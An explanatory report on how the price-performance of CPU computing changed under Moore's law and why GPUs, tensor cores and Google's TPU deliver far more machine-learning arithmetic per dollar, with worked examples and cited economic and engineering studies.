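# GPU and AI chip price-performance compared with CPU-based Moore's law forecasts

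## What is Moore's law, and how fast did CPU computing get cheaper?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading-edge computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electronic switch, and a chip does arithmetic by turning large numbers of them on and off. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965. For roughly four decades, chips with more transistors were also faster and did the same work for less money, and people came to use "Moore's law" loosely for all three trends.

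Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters adopted the loose sense of Moore's law. Training an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it does a task well, takes a great deal of arithmetic, so forecasters have to estimate how much arithmetic a dollar will buy in later years to predict when some level of AI will be affordable. For a long time, the obvious record to extend was that of the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer, which runs varied instructions quickly one after another. Machine learning has since moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and to chips that companies design specially for it. Whether the old forecasts were wrong, and by how much, depends partly on how fast CPU price-performance improved. Published estimates of the time it took to improve tenfold range from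 about four years to nearly eight, and economists still disagree about what happened after 2004.

### Density, speed and price

Strictly, Moore's law is about density, the number of transistors in a given area of silicon. Moore first predicted that it would double every year, then in 1975 revised the period to two years. The popular 18-month version comes from memory chips. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), from the mid-1970s a new generation of these chips arrived every three years with four times the capacity of the last, which is a doubling every 18 months. The two-year figure fits processors well. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors and Intel's Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million, which is one doubling every 2.05 years.

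Clock speed is a separate quantity. A processor has an internal clock that paces its work, and clock speed is the number of ticks per second (a 3 gigahertz chip ticks three billion times). Speed in operations per second depends on the clock and on how much the chip gets done per tick. The economist William Nordhaus, writing in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), gives the simplest form of the link, for millions of instructions per second (MIPS):

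MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10^6)

A chip with several processing units, or cores, can in principle multiply that by the number of cores.

For machine learning, the useful unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of decimal-like numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) at a given precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number: 64 in FP64, 32 in FP32, and 16 in FP16. Operations on fewer bits need less hardware but are less exact, so FLOP/s figures at different precisions are not directly comparable.

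Price-performance is speed per dollar of hardware price, in FLOP/s per dollar. FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations a dollar buys over the hardware's working life or rental period. To convert one to the other, a forecaster has to assume how long the chip lasts and how heavily its owner uses it. Nordhaus assumed a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. On those assumptions, a $1,000 machine costs about $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before running costs. An owner who ran the same machine all 8,760 hours of the year would get more than four times as much computing for the money.

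Transistor density and computer speed rose together for long enough to look like one trend, but the link between them is loose. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. The Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton extended his work to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) and found that CPU performance grew more slowly than Moore's law in every period they examined, starting in 1998. Using transistor counts to estimate speed would therefore have given figures that were too low in the 1980s and 1990s and too high afterwards.

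From density to cost the gap can be just as wide. Flamm writes the manufacturing cost of a transistor as a product:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of silicon × silicon area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing technology cut the smallest feature on a chip by about 30% in length, which halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). If the cost of processing a given area stays flat, a new generation every three years makes transistors 21% cheaper each year, and one every two years makes them nearly 30% cheaper. The cost did not stay flat. By the figures Intel gave its shareholders in 2015, the silicon area per transistor fell to about 4% of its former size between 2002 and 2014, a 25-fold gain in density. Processing each area of silicon became about 2.5 times as expensive over the same years, so the cost per transistor fell only about ninefold. (Flamm finds the regularity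 of Intel's density numbers puzzling and suspects a fitted trend in place of factory averages.)

A chip's price depends on the manufacturer's profit margin as well as the cost of making it. Intel dominated the processor market, and *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, a study for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, raises the possibility that part of the fall in Intel's prices came from changes in its profit margins. A forecast of how many transistors will fit on a chip in ten years is therefore not enough to predict how fast the chip will run, what it will cost to make, or what the buyer will pay.

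### Doubling times and what they compound to

Most of the literature states growth as a doubling time of T years. The yearly growth factor is then 2^(1/T), and a tenfold gain takes about 3.32 × T years, because 10 ≈ 2^3.32. Small differences in T compound quickly. The four values of T below match or are close to estimates of price-performance growth that the research organisation Epoch AI lists in its review of earlier work, which represents Moore's law as a two-year doubling.

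| Doubling time | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold gain | Gain over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 59% | 5.0 | 256× |
| 2 years | 41% | 6.6 | 64× |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 8.3 | 28× |
| 4.4 years | 17% | 14.6 | 6.6× |

Economists often report logarithmic rates, but they don't all use the same logarithm. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so a rate of 69.3% a year is a doubling, while Coyle and Hampton use base 10, so a doubling is 30.1%. A cost decline of "25% a year" therefore means a tenfold fall in about nine years in Nordhaus's tables and in four years in Coyle and Hampton's. After conversion to the same logarithm, the CPU figures for 2000 to 2005 look much like those for the years before, but comparing the unconverted rates would suggest that progress collapsed around 2000.

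### The long-run record

Nordhaus assembled the longest series, with prices and performance for 253 devices, from the abacus and the mechanical adding machine to the personal computers of 2006. He set computing power at one for a person with pencil and paper who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. No single test covers such a range of devices, so he chained several together: addition time for the early machines, formulas combining arithmetic speed and memory for mainframes, and standard test programs for modern computers. To check the chained index for drift, he had a 1.7 gigahertz Dell perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. A formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based on arithmetic speed, memory and word length, rated the Dell at 470 billion times manual speed on that test, and the chained index put it at 410 billion.

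Between 1850 and 2006 the price of a unit of computing fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Nearly all of that decline came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year, which means performance per dollar doubled every 1.9 years. After 1980 the rate was 64% a year, and the doubling time was 1.1 years.

Growth was uneven even within those spans. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade estimates correspond to a doubling every 1.5 years in 1945–55, every 3.2 years in 1975–85, and about every 11 months in 1985–95. He could not establish the cause of the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which decade's trend is extended. Over 12 years, the 1975–85 trend would have predicted about a 13-fold gain, and the 1985–95 trend more than 7,000-fold.

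AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled several such estimates in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). It reports the rate in the first version of Nordhaus's work, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), as 55% a year since 1940. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended a related series to 2014. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 roadmap for emulating brains on computers also contains hardware forecasts, fitted separate trends for instructions and for floating-point arithmetic. The last long series comes from a list on Wikipedia.

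| Series | Measure of computing | Period | Years to a tenfold gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001) | standard operations | since 1940 | about 5 |
| Same | same | 1980s and 1990s | about 4 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | since 1940 | about 5 |
| Same | same | 2000–2014 | about 4 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | since the 1940s | 5.6 |
| Same | FLOP/s | since the 1940s | 7.7 |
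| Wikipedia list | FLOP/s | 54 years to about 2015 | about 4 |
| AI Impacts | peak FP32 speed, or the Passmark test | about 2011–2017 | 10 to 16 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different units. An instruction can be almost anything a processor does, such as moving a number or comparing two of them, while a FLOP is a particular kind of arithmetic operation, and processor speeds for the two grew at different rates. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that FLOP/s grew as MIPS to the power 0.89. At constant machine prices, that would lengthen their 5.6-year figure for MIPS to about 6.3 years for FLOP/s, still well short of their 7.7-year estimate. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different machines and dates in the two samples, and the margin of error on the FLOP/s figure is wide (6.5 to 9.2 years).

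Estimates also depend on the period they cover, because series that start in the 1940s include the slow 1970s, while those that start in 1980 or later do not. All the estimates AI Impacts found for recent decades, up to the early 2010s, fall between 3.5 and 4 years, regardless of the unit.

The agreement between series is less reassuring than it looks because some of them share data. The Nordhaus and the Muehlhauser and Rieber figures both come largely from a dataset by Moravec, who also used it to forecast machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom used a CPU price list by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used in his 2007 paper. AI Impacts called the Wikipedia list dubious because it had only two entries from before 1990 and its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any the group could find on sale. The group therefore set aside the list's four-year figure and preferred 7.7 years as the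 long-run trend in FLOP/s per dollar.

The measured rate of improvement can depend on the test used, even when the machines are identical. Nordhaus compared two popular test suites on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved 38% a year on one suite and 24% a year on the other, and inquiries to the publishers did not explain the difference.

Over 20 years, a tenfold gain every four years compounds to a factor of 100,000, while a tenfold gain every 7.7 years compounds to a factor of about 400. A forecaster who cited "the historical trend in computing costs" could have meant either rate. Machine learning runs on floating-point arithmetic, so the slower rate was more relevant, but it was also less certain.

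### What ended in the mid-2000s

Until about 2004, chipmakers could raise clock speeds with each generation of smaller transistors without making chips run hotter. They relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that a transistor's power use falls in proportion to its area, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If a transistor's length shrinks by 30%, its area halves, so twice as many fit on the same chip. Each one switches in 30% less time, which lets the clock run about 40% faster, and draws half the power, so the chip's total heat stays the same.

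The rule failed when transistors became so small that their power use no longer fell in proportion to their area. Each new generation then produced more heat in the same space, and higher clock speeds made it worse. Around 2003 and 2004, Intel and others reached the limit of how much heat affordable cooling could remove. They gave up on designs that relied on a faster clock, and clock speeds fell in the next designs. Flamm notes that for many years afterwards the fastest processor Intel shipped ran at 4 gigahertz.

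Moore's law in the strict sense continued after 2004. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that the average interval between Intel's manufacturing generations was 1.9 years in both 1994–2004 and 2004–2014, so transistor counts alone would have shown no change in 2004. The next generation took much longer. Intel's 14-nanometre process arrived in 2014, and according to Flamm, the company did not expect products from its successor before late 2019.

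With transistors still shrinking but clock speeds no longer rising, chipmakers used the extra transistors to add cores. Four cores can do four times as much work per clock cycle as one, but only if the software can divide its work four ways, and much software cannot. Under Amdahl's law, if a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, the program speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n). With 90% of the work parallel, eight cores make a program 4.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Heat also became a problem again, because a chip with many small cores may not be able to run them all at full speed at once. Researchers called the idle part "dark silicon", and one projection had it reaching half of a chip's cores by 2018.

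Scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body that publishes results from standard sets of programs, show the effect on speed. SPEC's "speed" score times a single task, while its "rate" score runs many copies of a task at once, so it better reflects extra cores. Byrne and colleagues report that the SPEC performance of Intel's desktop chips grew 60% a year in the 1990s and 41% a year from 2000 to 2004. From 2004 to 2013 it grew 29% a year, even on the rate score. Flamm, using somewhat different data, found that floating-point speed grew 64% a year in the late 1990s and 25% a year from 2005 to 2016. Machine learning consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided almost perfectly among many cores, so it is well suited to GPUs.

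### Did CPUs stop getting cheaper?

Official US statistics suggested that microprocessor price declines slowed along with growth in speed, when they would have had to accelerate to keep speed per dollar growing at the same rate. By Flamm's calculation, the US producer price index for microprocessors fell by nearly 50% a year around the turn of the century, by 11% a year in 2007–2011 and by 3% a year in 2011–2015. Taken at face value, a 3% annual fall would take 23 years to halve the price.

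Byrne and colleagues argued that much of this slowdown was an illusion. The official index used a matched-model method, which follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next. That works if a chip's price drops when a better one appears. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but it did so for only about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012. Suppose a $200 chip stays at $200 while a new chip, 40% faster, also goes on sale at $200. The matched-model index does not change, even though the price of a given amount of speed has fallen by 29%.

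Their alternative was a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate price changes from quality changes. For each pair of adjacent years they fitted an equation of this form to the prices of Intel desktop chips:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 if the price is from the second year) + error

The coefficient d measures how much the price fell for a chip of given performance. They had SPEC scores for 177 chips, and their preferred version used only prices from each chip's first four quarters on the market. Later list prices were suspect because Intel might have been giving large customers undisclosed discounts, or because few people might still have been buying old chips at the old price.

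On this measure, quality-adjusted prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, against 6% in the official index. An earlier working paper by the same economists, *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), found 43% against 8% for 2008 to 2013, so starting a year earlier barely changes the gap. At 42% a year, performance per dollar doubled about every 15 months, which would be close to Nordhaus's rate for the 1980s and 1990s. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the 42% figure to all of 2004 to 2013, although it covers only 2009 to 2013.

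Flamm disputes the result, arguing that the undiminished decline is most likely an artefact of variables missing from the regression. He built his own hedonic index from Intel's list prices and from retail prices, controlling for many chip features, including clock speed, cores, cache memory, power rating and built-in graphics, and found a marked slowdown. He argues for including them all because features affect both what buyers will pay and what a chip costs to make, and because their effect on performance varies too much between test programs for a single average score to stand in for them. He also points out that price declines slowed for other kinds of chip. Memory chip prices fell at half their former rate or less after 2011, which disagreement about Intel's list prices could not explain.

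Byrne and colleagues had anticipated part of this. When they replaced the SPEC score with technical features in their regression, the estimated price declines slowed sharply after 2004, much as they do in the official index. They took this as evidence against using the features. Clock speed was a good proxy for performance until 2004, but then it stopped rising while performance kept improving, so a regression that relies on it will miss the later gains.

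The disagreement thus comes down to what to hold constant, and both choices can bias the result. If high-scoring chips also have other features that buyers pay for, a regression with the SPEC score alone attributes the whole premium to speed and gives each gain in speed too much weight. But leaving out features that improve every year has the opposite effect, making the price decline look too small. A simpler calculation avoids the regression. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of a new chip fell 11% a year over 2000–2013, and that performance rose 29% a year for most of that time. Together these figures imply that the price of a given amount of performance fell by about 31% a year, so performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years. That decline is slower than the hedonic index shows and much faster than the official one shows.

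In a later and broader check, Coyle and Hampton divided CPU release prices by SPEC scores for 2000 to 2022 and estimated a separate trend for each of three periods. The table shows their rates as the number of years it took the cost of computing to fall tenfold.

| SPEC score | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 3.9 | 9.1 | 20 |
| Floating point, rate | 3.8 | 9.6 | 24 |
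| Integer, speed | 9.1 | 16 | 42 (not distinguishable from no change) |
| Floating point, speed | 6.5 | 12 | cost rose |

The decline slows in every row after 2005 and again after 2015, although the changes are not statistically significant for the integer speed score. The paper's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", which is hard to reconcile with these CPU estimates, where the average rate of decline more than halves after 2005. SPEC results overrepresent high-end servers, some of the prices come from hobbyists' websites, and the pandemic and demand from AI may have pushed up prices towards the end. Even so, CPUs probably got cheaper more slowly after 2005, though the size of the slowdown up to about 2013 is disputed. The evidence for a severe slowdown after 2015 is strong. After 2015, the cost of GPU computing fell nearly six times as fast as the CPU average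 on the same logarithmic scale.

The most optimistic reading of the CPU evidence is of limited use for AI forecasts. Byrne and colleagues measured desktop processors on a mixture of everyday and scientific programs, and a 42% fall in the price of running that mixture is weak evidence about the price of a floating-point multiplication on the hardware AI developers buy.

### The arithmetic of a hardware forecast

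A forecast of computing power for AI, once it has a hardware trend, is a multiplication:

compute available (FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Pilz and colleagues state this formally, with hardware price-performance as the function that turns an investment in dollars into a budget of operations. Written out, the second term is itself a product:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of use × utilisation

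Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. A hypothetical chip that costs $10,000 and has a peak speed of 10^14 FLOP/s delivers 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at peak. Three years of continuous use is about 95 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation a dollar buys about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP, excluding the cost of electricity and buildings. At that rate, $10 million buys about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

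Growth in spending and growth in FLOP per dollar also multiply, so their doubling rates (1/T, where T is the doubling time) add up to the doubling rate of compute. If spending doubles every year and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, then after five years a developer spends 32 times as much and gets four times as much compute per dollar, for 128 times the compute in total. Five of those seven doublings came from spending, so someone who saw only the total might wrongly credit all of it to better chips.

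The hardware term depends on two numbers from past data: how much computing a dollar buys today and how fast that amount grows. If the forecaster starts from a chip that does a tenth as much arithmetic per dollar as the one developers will really use, every year of the forecast is too low by a factor of ten. An error in the growth rate starts small and compounds. Assuming a doubling time of 2.5 years when the true figure is two makes the forecast 2.3 times too low after 12 years and 5.3 times too low after 24. The two errors can also offset each other. A forecaster who started from a CPU, and so from too low a level, but assumed the 1.5-year doubling of the best decades could be roughly right about some particular year.

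## Why do GPUs and AI chips do more machine-learning arithmetic per dollar than CPUs?

Training a neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all recent AI, consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication. A GPU multiplies matrices several times faster than a CPU of similar price because it uses most of its circuitry for arithmetic, whereas a CPU uses most of its circuitry to run varied programs quickly. Google and Nvidia later built circuits that do little besides multiply matrices, which widened the gap. Buyers got each of these gains once, when they changed chips, in addition to any yearly improvement.

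### Training as matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Training adjusts the weights. If a layer's weights are in a table with one row per unit, and the inputs for a batch of examples are in a second table with one column per example, multiplying the two tables, or matrices, gives every sum for the whole batch.

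Suppose a layer has three inputs and two units and processes a batch of four examples. Each unit needs three multiplications and three additions per example (counting the first addition, to a running total of zero), so the layer needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 multiply-add pairs. Training needs two more matrix products of the same size, one to carry the errors in the layer's output back to its inputs and one to calculate how much each weight contributed to those errors. The three products together take 72 multiply-adds, or 144 FLOP. The remaining work is 16 steps for the simple function, forwards and backwards, and 12 FLOP to update the six weights. Even in this tiny layer, matrix multiplication is 84% of the total.

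In general:

FLOP per training step = 6 × inputs × units × batch size

A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units and a batch of 100 needs 600 million FLOP for its three matrix products, and everything else adds less than 0.4%. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes a Stanford training system built from off-the-shelf parts, in which these products were three of the four most-used computations.

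Matrix multiplication is easy to divide among many cores because no entry of the result depends on any other. The sequence of steps is also the same whatever the numbers are.

### Where a CPU's transistors go

A CPU has to run programs whose next step often depends on the result of the last one. Main memory is slow, so the CPU keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast on-chip memories. When a program reaches a fork, a branch predictor picks the likelier path and the core starts work on it before the outcome is known. Other circuits find later instructions that are ready and start them out of order. These features make a single task finish sooner, but they take up chip area and power that could have gone to arithmetic.

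GPU designers started from graphics, where millions of pixels need the same calculation and a delay to any one of them does not matter. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, a paper by Intel engineers, give the specifications of a consumer chip of each kind:

| | Intel Core i7-960 (CPU) | Nvidia GTX 280 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion |
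| Separate processors | 4 | 30 |
| FP32 numbers each handles at once | 4 | 8 |
| Clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 1.3 GHz |
| On-chip memory | 8 MB shared cache, plus smaller ones | 16 KB buffer per processor, plus small read-only caches |
| Peak FP32 speed, billion FLOP/s | 102 | 311 to 933 |

The GPU has twice as many transistors as the CPU and three to nine times the peak speed, so it gets between 1.5 and 4.6 times as much arithmetic out of each transistor. It has a much slower clock and almost no cache. Each of its processors keeps up to 32 groups of calculations in progress and switches to another group when one is waiting for data from memory. This works only if there is always plenty of other work to switch to, as in matrix multiplication.

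The GPU also needs fewer instructions to do the same arithmetic. Each of its processors fetches one instruction and applies it to 32 numbers, eight at a time over four clock cycles, while an i7-960 core applies an instruction to four numbers at most. Running fewer instructions matters because it reduces heat. Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, argued that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on computing performance. Horowitz's rough figures for chips with 45-nanometre transistors are about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an ordinary instruction, about 4 for an FP32 multiplication and about 1 for an addition. Nearly all of the 70 picojoules goes on fetching the instruction, reading its inputs and keeping track of it. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania give a similar ratio, with a processor instruction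 using 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

If one instruction drives k multiplications, the energy for each is roughly

4 + 70/k picojoules

which comes to 74 for a single multiplication, about 21 when four share an instruction and about 6 when 32 do. This is a best case, because the energy needed to move the numbers themselves does not shrink in the same way. Still, within the heat limit that stopped the rise in clock speeds, a design that spends less energy on each operation can do more of them per second. Silicon area costs money too, and arithmetic units that fill more of the chip spread that cost over more operations. Both savings lower the price of arithmetic for the buyer unless the manufacturer keeps them as profit.

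### Circuits that only multiply matrices

Matrix multiplication repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A fused multiply-add does both operations in one instruction, a × b + c, and rounds the result once instead of twice. Manufacturers count it as two FLOP, which accounts for most of the range in the GTX 280's peak speed. The card reaches 311 billion FLOP/s with one operation per unit per clock cycle, and 933 billion if every unit does a fused multiply-add and a separate circuit adds one more multiplication. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) counts a multiply-add as two operations, but other papers count it as one, so comparisons that ignore the difference can be off by a factor of two.

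Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in its V100 data-centre GPU in 2017, do a whole block of these steps at once. Each one multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiply-adds, in a single operation. The V100 has 640 of them. At a clock speed of 1.53 GHz, that gives

640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion FLOP/s

against 15.7 trillion for the chip's ordinary units at FP32. Half of the bits, FP16 in place of FP32, would have doubled the speed of the ordinary units, so the block design accounts for the other factor of four.

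The block design reduces the amount of data the chip has to fetch. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds need three inputs each, or 192 numbers. A 4 × 4 block does the same 64 multiply-adds with only the 48 numbers in its three matrices, because it uses each number four times. In general, an n × n block does n³ multiply-adds on 3n² inputs, so larger blocks reuse each number more.

Google took this much further in its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for inference, which means running networks that are already trained. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its speech-recognition networks would force it to double its data centres, which would be very expensive with CPUs. This prompted Google to design, build and deploy the TPU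 in 15 months, with the goal of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs.

The TPU's central component is a systolic array, a grid of 256 × 256 cells that each multiply and add. The chip loads one weight into each cell and keeps it there. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Running totals move down, and finished sums exit at the bottom.

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 array multiplies a matrix of inputs with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) by a matrix of weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The top row of cells receives 5 and then 7. The bottom row receives 6 and then 8, starting one tick later, so that each input arrives at the same time as the total it contributes to.

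| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) | Results out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | | 23 |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 | 31, 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 | 46 |

The product has rows (23, 34) and (31, 46). The array read each input from memory once and used it in two cells, and it never wrote a partial total back to memory. In the TPU's array, 256 cells use each input. The blanks in the table are idle cells, but a longer batch fills them. The TPU also starts the next block of work before the previous one has left the array.

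The TPU has 65,536 cells running at 700 MHz and peaks at 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, which need less hardware to multiply than floating-point numbers. It runs at a quarter of that speed, or 23 trillion operations per second, with 16-bit weights and inputs. That is still eight times the FP32 peak of the GPU chip Google compared it with, so using 8-bit integers explains only part of the TPU's advantage.

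The TPU has very little instruction overhead. One 12-byte instruction, applied to a batch of 200 inputs, triggers 13 million multiply-adds. The chip has no caches, branch predictors or circuits for running instructions out of order. Control logic takes up 2% of its area, compared with 37% for data buffers and 30% for computing circuits.

Specialisation makes a chip less flexible, a trade-off that *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) describes as one of the two forces that shape the market for machine-learning chips. The TPU, for example, has a 256 × 256 grid of cells, so it must split a 600 × 600 matrix into nine tiles, leaving many cells idle on the tiles at the edges. A 512 × 512 grid would have a higher peak speed but would process this matrix more slowly. Google estimates that it would need only four tiles, but each would take four times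 as long, increasing the total time from 18 to 32 microseconds.

### How much faster were GPUs in practice?

*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009), from Stanford, was one of the first careful comparisons of GPUs and CPUs for neural networks. It tested a GTX 280 GPU against a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running a fast library of matrix routines. Both trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network layer, on a million small patches of natural images.

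| Weights in the model | CPU, two cores | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13× |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16× |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68× |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73× |

The largest speed-up overstates the GPU's advantage. Between the second and third rows, the model becomes about nine times larger, while the GPU's time grows 7.5-fold and the CPU's grows 31-fold. Raina and colleagues credit the GPU's ability to spread large matrices over many blocks of work, but the speed-up jumped mainly because the CPU program became slower per weight. The CPU's time per weight more than tripled, while the GPU's fell by only about 15%.

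Peak speeds also suggest that faster arithmetic alone cannot explain a 73-fold gain. If each core of that CPU could do eight FP32 operations per clock cycle, like the cores in Intel's i7-960, its two cores together peaked at about 50 billion FLOP/s. The GTX 280's peak, by the most generous count, is about 18 times that.

Other tasks in the same paper gained less. A network whose units each looked at one patch of a larger image ran about ten times faster on the GPU, because it needed many small matrix products instead of a few large ones. Sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, ran 5 to 15 times faster, though against a CPU program written in Matlab, which is not a fair test of the chip. Raina and colleagues also found that moving data between the computer's main memory and the GPU could take far longer than the calculation, so they kept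 the weights on the card throughout. (Their illustration, in which arithmetic takes 0.5% of the 20 milliseconds needed to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, implies a speed about 20 times the card's peak, so the true share must have been larger.)

### Intel's reply

The Intel paper responded to claims of this kind, some of which were that GPUs ran 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. Lee and colleagues compared the chips on 14 computations that divide well among many processors, including matrix multiplication, sorting and collision detection, using tuned code for both. The GTX 280 was on average 2.5 times faster than the i7-960. Only one computation, collision detection, ran more than ten times faster on the GPU, because it could use a circuit built for graphics textures. Two, sorting and a physics solver, ran faster on the CPU. The comparison favoured the GPU by excluding the time to move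 data to the card.

Lee and colleagues attributed the larger claimed GPU speedups to unfair comparisons. Many studies had compared carefully tuned GPU programs with untuned CPU programs, and some had used a laptop CPU. This objection fits the Stanford results reasonably well, since the dual-core CPU used there had about half the peak speed of the quad-core i7-960, and the CPU code slowed sharply on large models.

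Nvidia replied, in a statement published by the news site DV Hardware, that Intel had used a previous-generation Nvidia GPU and, it believed, had not optimised the code. The blogger mrb also objected to the GPU's age in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, because the GTX 280 had gone on sale in June 2008 and the CPU was much newer. The objection about age is fair, but the one about optimisation is harder to accept, because Intel's paper describes tuning most of the programs separately for each chip and, for matrix multiplication, using code that GPU specialists had already published.

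For matrix multiplication, the paper gives 364 billion FLOP/s on the GPU and 94 billion on the i7-960 CPU, a 3.9-fold gap. This is the paper's most important result for neural networks, and it is well above the 2.5-fold average. The gap in peak speed was ninefold, but the CPU reached 92% of its peak while the GPU reached 39% of the highest estimate of its peak. Coates and colleagues later measured 1,080 billion FLOP/s on Nvidia's newer GTX 680 and 1,221 billion on an overclocked GTX 580. These speeds are 11 to 13 times the i7-960's, though by then Intel had faster CPUs as well.

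Intel's average is a weak guide to machine learning because most of the 14 computations are nothing like those in a neural network. Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues also urged caution in *On the limits of GPU acceleration* (2010), but their evidence came from scientific programs with sparse matrices and irregular memory use, which make it harder to keep all of a GPU's units busy.

A fourfold gap for matrix multiplication is consistent with an older test cited in Dai (2019), *Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks*, in which a GeForce 6800 Ultra GPU ran handwritten-digit recognition networks 3.3 times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4 CPU. The i7-960 CPU and the GTX 280 GPU were both high-end consumer products that sold for hundreds of dollars, so their speed ratio, about fourfold at FP32, is a fair first estimate of the gain per dollar.

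### From one card to a cluster

AlexNet made GPUs the standard tool of machine learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained this neural network for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming GPUs and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs classify photographs. According to Hwang, AlexNet got its error rate below 25%, which no team had done in 2010 or 2011.

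The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. By Desislavov and colleagues' count, AlexNet needs 1.42 billion FLOP to classify one image, and training takes about three times as much. Krizhevsky and his co-authors ran through 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the total is

3 × 1.42 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP

This comes to about 480 billion FLOP/s for each of the two cards over five and a half days, or 40% of what Coates and colleagues got from an overclocked GTX 580 on pure matrix multiplication. An i7-960 running at its full 94 billion FLOP/s would have needed about eight weeks to do the same arithmetic. On these figures, each GPU did the work of about five such CPUs, which is close to Intel's ratio.

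The gap between Google's and Stanford's clusters looks much larger. In 2012 Google trained a network with over a billion weights to pick out faces and cats in YouTube stills. Its system, DistBelief, used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for a few days. At Stanford, Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar design in a couple of days on three machines with four GTX 680 GPUs each, and got similar results. With 16 machines, they trained a network with 11 billion weights in about three days.

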